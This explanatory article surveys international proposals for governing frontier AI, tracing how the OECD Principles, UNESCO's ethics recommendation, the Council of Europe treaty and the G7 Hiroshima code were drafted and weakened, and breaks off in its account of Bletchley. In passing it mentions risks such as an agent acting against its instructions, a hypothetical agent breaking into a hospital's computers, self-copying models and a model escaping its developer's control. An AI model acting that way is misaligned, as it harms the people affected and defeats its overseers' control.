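# International and multi-stakeholder proposals for governing frontier AI models

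## Frontier models, the bodies that discuss them, and how their texts are adopted

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023 governments, international organisations, companies and civil society groups have made many proposals for governing them, which differ on how much of the governance should be international. For example, on 2 September 2026 ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Three weeks later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, asked the UN Security Council for common international standards on measuring and testing frontier models, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

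### Frontier models and why their risks cross borders

A general-purpose model can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks, while a narrow system does one job, such as reading scans. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so it can lose that status when better models appear. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and the EU's AI Act uses its own legal category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", for the most capable models, whose providers have extra duties. Developers increasingly run their models as agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight.

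Very few organisations can build frontier models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess a frontier model.

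The effects of frontier models spread much further than the ability to build them. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack computers in a third. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can copy and run it. Misuse of these open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to the research institute IISD's account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that governments commissioned at the first AI summit. An agent that acts against its instructions over the internet can also act outside its developer's country. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone, Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

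That argument shows that a country can be harmed by a model it has no power to inspect, but it doesn't settle whether common rules are the remedy. A government with developers within its borders can regulate them by domestic law and may see little reason to share the decision. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the G20 meeting that adopting the Carolina Principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). A country with no developers has fewer options. It can restrict access to its market or seek an agreement with others.

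No single body is in charge of governing frontier AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has worked on it since 2023, and a series of AI summits began that year at Bletchley Park in England. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty. China is building a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The UN has the widest membership, with 193 states in its General Assembly. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue that the smaller groups can move faster on technical standards but leave out most of the world. They count 118 countries excluded from existing international initiatives.

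### The path of a proposal

Most texts begin with a mandate, a decision that assigns someone to produce a text or hold a meeting and sets the scope. A mandate can exclude a subject before drafting begins. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the UN's scientific panel and annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military AI, so neither mandate covers autonomous weapons.

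The zero draft, the first complete version, comes next. Whoever writes it "holds the pen" and decides which suggestions enter later versions. A member state does this for most General Assembly resolutions, and only member states and the Assembly's president may formally submit a text, according to the UN guide *Action Phase*. A company or campaign group therefore needs a government to submit its proposal. In larger negotiations, the president appoints ambassadors as facilitators. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that covers AI and other technologies, according to the UN page *Global Digital Compact*. In other bodies, the host often has the advantage. As G20 host, the United States proposed the Carolina Principles, which a working group spent several months settling.

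The Compact's timetable had governments negotiate the text and other groups give their views. Governments went through the zero draft in three meetings in April and May 2024. Companies, researchers and civil society had one separate meeting, on 24 April, and could expect periodic updates, IISD reported. In the letter accompanying the next version (United Nations, 2024), the facilitators said they had drawn on input from member states and observers, which are states and organisations with a seat but no vote. This counts as a multi-stakeholder process, a term for any process in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, with or without a say in the final text. Who has a say matters because the groups have different priorities. In the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank help for poorer countries first, while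 most other groups ranked safety first, Tanner and colleagues write.

Wording tends to soften in redrafting. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* shows that an objective to "govern" emerging technologies such as AI in the Compact's zero draft became one to "enhance international governance" of them in the first revision. In late August the facilitators put the text under a silence procedure, under which it would pass unless a government objected by a deadline. Several governments objected, to more than 20 paragraphs in total. Surasky (2024) found that only one paragraph changed in the next version, so a late objection does not guarantee a change.

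An adopted proposal can still falter during follow-up, when someone has to turn its promises into institutions, dates and money. The Compact promised the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, but the Assembly did not agree their terms until August 2025. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, which leaves it reliant on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

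### Kinds of text

The weakest product of a meeting is the chair's summary, called a co-chairs' summary when two people preside. The chairs write it, and governments do not negotiate it and are not bound by it. Resolution 79/325 provides for such a summary after each Global Dialogue.

A declaration states what governments jointly believe or intend. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that the text is not binding, as the Samoa Ombudsman notes in *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). A company commitment is a developer's promise to a government or a summit. It can be far more specific than a declaration, but the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment.

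Codes of practice go into operational detail. Companies may choose whether to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models, but the code is backed by binding law, and signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A General Assembly resolution has the backing of the whole UN membership and can create UN bodies. *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that such a resolution is only a recommendation to states; only the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind them. Treaties rank highest and are law for every state that consents to them. This ranking reflects formal standing, and its middle is debatable, since the EU's code probably influences a developer more than a General Assembly resolution influences a government.

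### Consensus, votes, endorsement and ratification

Most of these bodies prefer to adopt texts by consensus, meaning that no participating government formally objects, which is a lower bar than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, stress that a state can join a consensus while rejecting parts of the text. In July 2025 the United States let a UN report on cybersecurity pass, then dissociated itself from four passages because they mentioned gender or the Sustainable Development Goals. News reports blur the distinction between consensus and unanimity. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) called the G20 agreement, adopted without a vote, unanimous, while the host's announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026),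 used the word consensus.

A single objection can block consensus, and delegations use that power to extract concessions. The power is weaker when the other delegations can fall back on a vote. The G7 never votes, so each member in effect has a veto. At the 2013 conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, three states objected and the president ruled that there was no consensus, as DIPublico recounts in *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* The General Assembly, which can vote, adopted the treaty days later over the three states' opposition.

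The Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting yes or no, and important ones, such as peace and security, by two thirds. The possibility of a vote discourages governments from holding out. When Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, to which the Global Digital Compact is annexed, the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. It then adopted the Pact without a vote. Voting still has a drawback for governments. Ebo and Prizeman observe that later negotiators are less likely to accept words from a contested text as "agreed language", wording they can reuse without reopening the argument.

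With endorsement, by contrast, a government or company adds its name to a finished text, and those that dislike it can decline without stopping others from signing. Drafters can therefore keep stronger wording, though with fewer signatures.

After negotiators adopt a treaty's text, governments sign it, but where the treaty requires ratification, signing doesn't yet bind the state. A signature obliges the state only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after approval at home. Many treaties take effect only once a set number of states have ratified them.

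### The ten proposals

Ten ideas recur across these bodies, under varying names.

- Testing before release: someone checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to do this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Tanner and colleagues report. The Center is an AI safety or security institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.
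- Capability thresholds: levels of measured ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. A rule might demand tighter security once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.
- Published safety frameworks: a developer states publicly which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It might promise, for example, to withhold a model that can break into power-grid software unaided.
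- Independent assessment: people whom the developer does not employ examine the model or the company. An outside auditor might rerun the company's own tests. The UN panel called the institutions for this work "embryonic".
- Incident reporting: developers tell authorities, and authorities tell one another, when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. A company whose agent broke into a hospital's computers abroad would have to notify that country.
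- Red lines: outright prohibitions of a use or behaviour of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- Licensing: a developer needs official permission to build or release a frontier model, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. Bengio asked the Security Council for such a system, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejects the idea: it invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.
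- Limits on computing power or pace: a ceiling on the computation that goes into training a model, or on how fast capabilities may grow. States might agree, say, to allow no training run above a certain size until methods of control improve.
- An international agency: a permanent body with its own staff and powers. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material.
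- Capacity-building: help for countries that lack the computing power, data, skills or institutions to develop and govern AI. A shared computing centre for several African universities would be an example.

Some of these overlap, but a company's own pre-release testing is not independent assessment, and a threshold has little effect unless someone measures whether a model has crossed it.

### Recording what happened to a proposal

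A proposal counts as "taken up" if the adopted text makes it a commitment, "weakened" if the text only mentions it or states it as an aim, and "left out" if it is absent. These labels describe only the wording, and a proposal taken up in a declaration is still not legally binding.

Resolution 79/325 is a small example of a text that was weakened during drafting. Paragraph 8 of the third revision (United Nations, 2025) provided for talks on a further resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly was to adopt before its review of the Compact. The drafters had reworded the paragraph by the fourth revision, dated 17 July (United Nations, 2025). The adopted version calls for governments to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" and no longer provides for another resolution.

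Comparing drafts this way shows when a change was made and how large it was, but seldom who wanted it. An omission alone is even weaker evidence of motive. A powerful government may have objected, nobody may have raised the idea, it may have fallen outside the mandate, or its supporters may have traded it for something else.

Statements by delegations are better evidence of a government's reasons, because the government puts its name to them. After the 2025 cybersecurity report, the United States explained that it regarded the Sustainable Development Goals as a form of global governance "inconsistent with United States sovereignty". But a government may state only the reasons it is comfortable making public. Leaks and briefings can reveal a position that it has not formally declared. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, on the eve of the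 G20 agreement, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The Carolina Principles are consistent with that position because they create no such body, but they contain no sentence against creating one. The briefing also can't show whether any other government had asked for one.

Participants' accounts can fill gaps of this kind, since the drafts don't record informal bargains. Many of these accounts come from meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. One example is Tanner and colleagues' summary of a discussion among AI policy specialists in July 2026. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether a judgment about the UN's Dialogue came from a diplomat who had negotiated it or from someone who had no part in it.

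## General principles and a treaty, 2018 to 2024

International organisations were writing rules for AI in general before frontier models became a subject of diplomacy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates economic policy, adopted a set of principles in 2019. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation on ethics in 2021, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty for signature in 2024. Experts did much of the early work at the OECD and UNESCO. Government delegations negotiated the treaty over two years, partly in private, and it lost more of its original content during drafting than the other two texts did.

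### The OECD Principles and the G20

The OECD's drafting began in 2018 with an informal expert group. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says the group had more than 50 people from different disciplines and sectors. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which are not OECD members.

The experts were asked to scope the principles, and governments kept control of the final wording. The group agreed on a description of an AI system and the stages of its life, and the OECD drew on that work for its draft. A committee of government officials responsible for digital policy then proposed the text, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They represented the OECD's 36 members and six partner countries: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and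 Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

The OECD Recommendation contains five principles for the people who build and run AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles call for inclusive growth, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. The recommendations include funding research and preparing workers. The text is not legally binding, and its principles mostly describe qualities that AI should have rather than steps that anyone must take. For example, a system should be robust and safe throughout its life, but no one has to test it before release or show the results to a regulator. This generality made it easy for governments with very different laws to accept the text.

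In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD's. This gave the wording some standing in countries that had not adopted the OECD version, including China and India. The G20 supported the five principles but only took note of the five recommendations for governments, which was a weaker endorsement.

The OECD has since revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system. To prepare for a fuller revision, officials reviewed how relevant the Recommendation remained. Their report to ministers, OECD (2024), includes governments' views on the main risks of advanced AI. Ministers adopted the new version in May 2024, largely in response to general-purpose AI and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The new version added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system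 that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also addressed false information that AI can spread, and asked for cooperation between developers, their suppliers and users, which matters when one company builds a product on another's model. The revision created no separate duties for the most capable models.

The definition has probably spread more widely than any of the principles. The Council of Europe copied it into its treaty almost word for word. In the treaty's Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe (2024) says it chose the definition because of the quality of the OECD's work and because it wanted countries to use common terms.

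### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO also started with experts, but it had to satisfy a much larger membership. In 2020 its Director-General appointed 24 specialists to write a draft, which they revised after a public consultation that summer. Governments negotiated the revised text in the spring and early summer of 2021, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that November.

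Like the OECD's, the Recommendation is non-binding, but it is far more detailed. It asks governments to introduce ethical impact assessments and says that developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market. It also says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). These are red lines in the sense used here, though they concern how governments and companies use AI, not what a frontier model can do. A long section covers help for poorer countries, including funding, expertise and infrastructure.

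This firmness is surprising because a text for 193 states is usually vaguer than one for 42. It may be partly because governments face few consequences for breaking a recommendation. China joined in adopting the text, although its government runs extensive surveillance. The United States, which later resisted strong wording elsewhere, had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

### Who negotiated the treaty

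In 2021 the Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body of the Council of Europe's 46 member governments, approved a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write a binding treaty. The new committee began work in 2022 and finished in March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Ministers adopted the treaty that May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

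In the mandate, ministers had already asked for an instrument that followed the Council of Europe's existing standards for protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, was "conducive to innovation", and contained "general common principles". The organisation also notes that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market side of AI. The treaty therefore applies only indirectly to a model that helps someone make a pathogen, through the rights of the people the model might harm.

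Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the talks. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The ministers had opened the talks to states "sharing the values and aims" of the Council, and neither China nor any African country took part. The European Commission negotiated for the EU but joined late because it wanted to finish the EU's AI Act first. In August 2022 it wrote to EU governments telling them not to engage further in the talks, according to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. EU countries make up 27 of the Council's 46 members, so for some months the outside states negotiated with a reduced European side.

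Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry had seats as observers, but their access was disputed. In January 2023 Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for a closed drafting group so that countries' positions would not become public. According to Statewatch, the committee never formally decided on the request, but the secretariat recorded a decision in the minutes anyway. Euractiv's anonymous sources said Washington had pressured the secretariat, which wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

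This account depends on unnamed people speaking to one news outlet, though others described the same arrangement. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, complained in *The CoE Convention on AI* that civil society could speak in plenary meetings while governments changed the text in separate drafting sessions. The group expected observers to have less than 24 hours to read the revised version at the final meeting in March 2024. The Council of Europe's statement that observers took part in the negotiations "together with States" is compatible with this, since they attended the plenaries.

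The drafts were less secret, and three successive texts became public during 2023. The committee's chair wrote the early versions with the secretariat's support, according to Global Partners Digital (2023), one of the observers. But where governments disagreed, the December 2023 draft lists rival clauses as "Option A" or "Option B" without naming any country.

### The dispute over private companies

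The hardest question was whether the treaty should require states to regulate companies as strictly as their own public bodies. The question matters for frontier models because private companies develop nearly all of them.

Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June, applied the treaty to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch described this draft as covering only the public sector, which fits some of its articles but not Article 4. In government comments from September 2022, several delegations said the treaty should cover the private sector. The British comments, which the UK had labelled initial views from officials, did not say this, and Statewatch thought they matched the American position.

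The wording survived in Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). By December 2023 the agreement had gone, and the draft published that month by the Council of Europe (2023) offered three alternatives:

- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with no distinction between public and private.
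- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For other private entities, each state would take "appropriate steps".
- Option C covered everyone in principle but let states address the risks from private entities "progressively".

The adopted Article 3 is closest to Option B. Each state "shall apply this Convention" to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other private activity, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

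The extent of a state's duty under the second route is open to argument. The Explanatory Report says that the duty is binding and that a state must do more than acknowledge the risks. It also says that new legislation is not necessarily required and that voluntary measures can count. A government could therefore argue that it had met its duty by encouraging developers to follow a voluntary code. The drafters expected states that chose this route to move on from it as their approach to regulating companies evolved, but the treaty sets no deadline for doing so.

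By October 2026, only three signatories had declared how they would cover companies under the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway and the EU chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose the looser option of taking other appropriate measures, so that option is more than a concession to Washington. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice.

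### From a list of bans to an assessment

The treaty's red lines weakened more sharply and much earlier than its coverage of companies. Article 14 of the June 2022 draft listed practices that "shall be banned", including social scoring that led to unjustified treatment and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions. A separate article let states ban other systems that posed unacceptable risks, if nothing else could reduce the danger.

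The revised draft of January 2023 dropped the list and required only that states' laws provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from July, was a little firmer and required states to put mechanisms for a ban in place. Article 16 of the final treaty is weaker. Each state "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it can comply without banning any of them.

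The chair removed the list after governments had sent in comments but before the committee's first full reading of the revised draft. The outside states' later bargaining can't have caused the change, though their written comments might have.

Negotiators dropped two smaller provisions after December 2023. One would have required publishing, where appropriate, information about efforts to identify and reduce risks, which is close to requiring a published safety framework. The other would have protected whistleblowers.

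The negotiations weakened some provisions but strengthened others. The December draft listed testing before release as an example of a measure that states might require "if appropriate". The final text gives testing its own paragraph and extends it to systems that are significantly modified after release. The adopted treaty also requires each state to report, within two years of joining, on what it has done to implement the treaty, which the 2022 draft did not require.

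### National security and research

The 2022 draft excluded only AI for national defence. By the end of 2023, governments were choosing among four versions of a further exemption for national security. Three of them covered only activities that related to "essential" security interests and complied with international law.

The final wording is looser because it drops the word "essential" and replaces a condition with an understanding. A state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", with the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it covers a company that adapts a model for an intelligence agency. The Council of Europe stresses that the treaty still covers ordinary policing where national security is not at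 stake, as well as the other uses of a system that also serves national security. States also keep their duties under existing human rights treaties.

The treaty does not cover national defence at all, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its work.

Another exemption, which bears more directly on frontier models, covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, the drafters expected its design and development to comply as well. But the treaty largely does not cover a model that a developer is still training or studying before release. Some of the dangers that worry safety researchers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, can arise at that stage.

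### Which of the ten proposals the texts contain

The table applies the labels "taken up", "weakened" and "left out" to the three texts, and uses the 2024 version of the OECD text. The G20's 2019 principles get the same labels as the OECD's.

| Proposal | OECD Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Left out | Taken up, for systems that may threaten human rights | Taken up, "where appropriate" |
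| Capability thresholds | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Published safety frameworks | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Independent assessment | Left out | Weakened | Weakened |
| Incident reporting | Left out | Left out | Weakened |
| Red lines | Left out | Taken up | Weakened |
| Licensing | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Limits on computing power or pace | Left out | Left out | Left out |
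| International agency | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Capacity-building | Weakened | Taken up | Weakened |

Some of the treaty's entries are hard to classify. It requires each state to have an independent body to oversee compliance, but does not require outside examination of any particular model. States are to exchange information about significant risks and effects "as appropriate", but developers have no duty to report incidents. Its Conference of the Parties, a periodic meeting of member states, can make recommendations but has no inspectors. The treaty only encourages members to help other states follow its terms.

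The 2019 and 2021 texts omit capability thresholds and limits on computing power, but this is weak evidence that governments rejected these ideas, since few officials were discussing them at the time. That explanation fits the treaty less well, because its drafters took account of the G7's Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI and the declaration from the Bletchley summit. They still wrote one set of rules for every AI system, from a benefits calculator to a frontier model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the treaty took on no obligation directed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

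### Was the compromise worth it?

Both campaigners and the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly criticised the treaty's weaker coverage of the private sector. The Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Karine Caunes, who directs CAIDP's European branch, said in a statement published by CAIDP that the treaty did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, those in the private sector.

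The usual reply is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Officials have made this case only indirectly. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, called the text "strong and balanced" and pointed to its "potentially global reach" in remarks published by Irish Tech News. The Explanatory Report justifies the flexibility given to states by their differing legal systems and traditions. Neither says that the United States would have rejected a treaty that fully covered companies. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* offers some support for a link, arguing that the setting in which states negotiated the treaty affected how it includes private actors. Together with Euractiv's account of the secretariat's eagerness for an American signature, this makes it plausible that full coverage of companies was traded for that signature, though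 no public document shows that anyone offered such a trade.

If wider membership was the aim, the results so far are modest. Five of the eleven outside states have signed the treaty, and none of the five has ratified it. The United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) counted no signatories from the developing world as of July 2025, although five Latin American states had helped to negotiate the text. Uruguay, one of those five, signed in September 2025. The other four have not signed, and neither have Australia and the Holy See.

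Europe has also been slow to sign and ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database still showed 21 on 23 October. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

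The treaty therefore binds no one yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed in its own name, so those three will most likely come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

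## The first agreements on frontier models: Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul

While the Council of Europe was still negotiating its treaty, other groups wrote the first international texts aimed at the most capable models. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers in October 2023. Two days later, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration, and in May 2024, 16 companies made a set of promises at a summit in Seoul. None of these texts is legally binding. The Seoul promises are the most specific.

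### How the G7 wrote its code

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, after generative AI had spread rapidly. By October their ministers had agreed on draft principles. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) promised to develop these principles with input from other countries, academia, business and civil society.

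Outsiders had little time to give that input. The European Commission ran a survey on the draft from 13 to 20 October, according to the law firm Wiggin. SIIA (2023), a US trade association for software and information companies, sent its comments to the State and Commerce Departments on 24 October. G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October.

In its survey, the Commission asked basic questions, such as which organisations the principles should cover and how to monitor compliance. The answers informed the EU's position in the final negotiations. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, proposed an extra principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI (Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*). The draft had eleven principles and the final code has eleven actions, none of which matches his proposal.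 The closest is that developers should work with community groups to choose problems for AI to solve. Perhaps no government supported the idea, but ten days was also very little time to change a list that ministers had already agreed.

The code was easy for its main audience to accept because neither American developers nor the EU had to change their plans. Inflection AI, an American developer, supported the code partly because it built on promises that companies had made at the White House that July and extended them beyond the United States (Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*). The EU was finishing its AI Act at the time, and the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the voluntary code as an international complement to the Act's binding rules.

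### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers models from development to use. Developers should test a model at several checkpoints before release, using their own staff and independent outsiders. The code lists dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the ability to attack computers, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also protect the model's weights from theft, including by employees.

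After release, developers should watch for misuse and new weaknesses, for instance by paying outsiders who find them. For every significant new model, they should publish a report covering its abilities, limits and safety test results. They should also "work towards" reporting incidents to one another and, where appropriate, to public authorities. The remaining actions cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards, the use of AI to address global problems, and the protection of personal data and copyright.

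The code gives developers no clear threshold for holding a model back. Testing should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", but the code sets no level at which a risk becomes unreasonable. It also states that developers should not build or release systems that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety. This resembles a red line, but each developer decides whether its own system has crossed it.

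### The OECD's questionnaire

In the code, the G7 also promised tools for monitoring whether developers followed it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to design them, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Seventeen organisations helped to shape the resulting questionnaire for developers, most of them companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025).

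The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025. It had 39 questions under seven headings, from how an organisation identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content. Organisations could answer in their own words and at any length. The OECD publishes the answers but does not assess them, and it has stressed that taking part is not a certification, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes.

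The first 19 reports came out that spring. The list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Meta and Mistral had helped design the questionnaire, but neither appears on the list.

By late November 2025, organisations had filed 24 reports, including nine from Japan, seven from the United States and none from China (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The rules excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. One of these countries was the United Arab Emirates, where two of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments are based.

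Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and only one focused on particular models. Most answers were general and hard to verify. For example, companies wrote that they attacked their own models to find weaknesses but rarely gave the results, and many did not distinguish their current practices from their plans. Some leading developers gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead. The Brookings Institution, which published the study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so its criticism of large developers is unlikely to reflect a bias against them.

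The OECD's own assessment, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was more favourable. Developers of highly capable models told the OECD that they used capability thresholds, and several organisations found that writing a report improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. Ema and colleagues heard similar accounts from 11 of the first organisations to file reports, seven of them Japanese. These accounts are self-reported, though companies are well placed to notice better internal coordination.

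Companies were much less willing to let others grade the reports. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, filers argued that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage participation. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that leaves it out. But if nobody compares the reports, a company gains little from having better safeguards than its rivals.

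The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. Some questions now have tick boxes as well as space for text, which makes answers easier to compare. The new version has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or use them, and it adds questions about agents. The OECD also wanted to reach "beyond large model developers", especially to smaller firms (OECD (2026)). More than 50 organisations pledged to file, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Google and Anthropic are not on the OECD (2026) list of pledges, although both filed in 2025 and can file again at any time.

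Between June and September 2026 the OECD received 31 reports under the new version, and it will analyse those that arrive by 15 January 2027 (OECD's *Inside AI risk management*). Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assess an agent together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach (OECD's *Governing agentic AI*), even though this access largely determines the damage an agent can do.

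The code remains in use, although the G7's leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in 2026. The code now produces more information about the AI industry in general than about frontier models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, found that 80% of the new questions concern subjects that EU rules also cover. This overlap makes reporting cheaper for companies that already comply with those rules, and makes the reports most useful where no such rules apply.

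### Bletchley and the agreement with China

The British government called the Bletchley summit and chose its subject. In September 2023 it published five objectives, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. It released the declaration on the first day, 1 November, so governments must have settled the wording before their ministers arrived. Leading developers and some researchers and civil society groups attended, but they had no vote on the text. Connected by Data helped organise an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI.

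The declaration warns that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. This was strong language for a text that both the United States and China accepted. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

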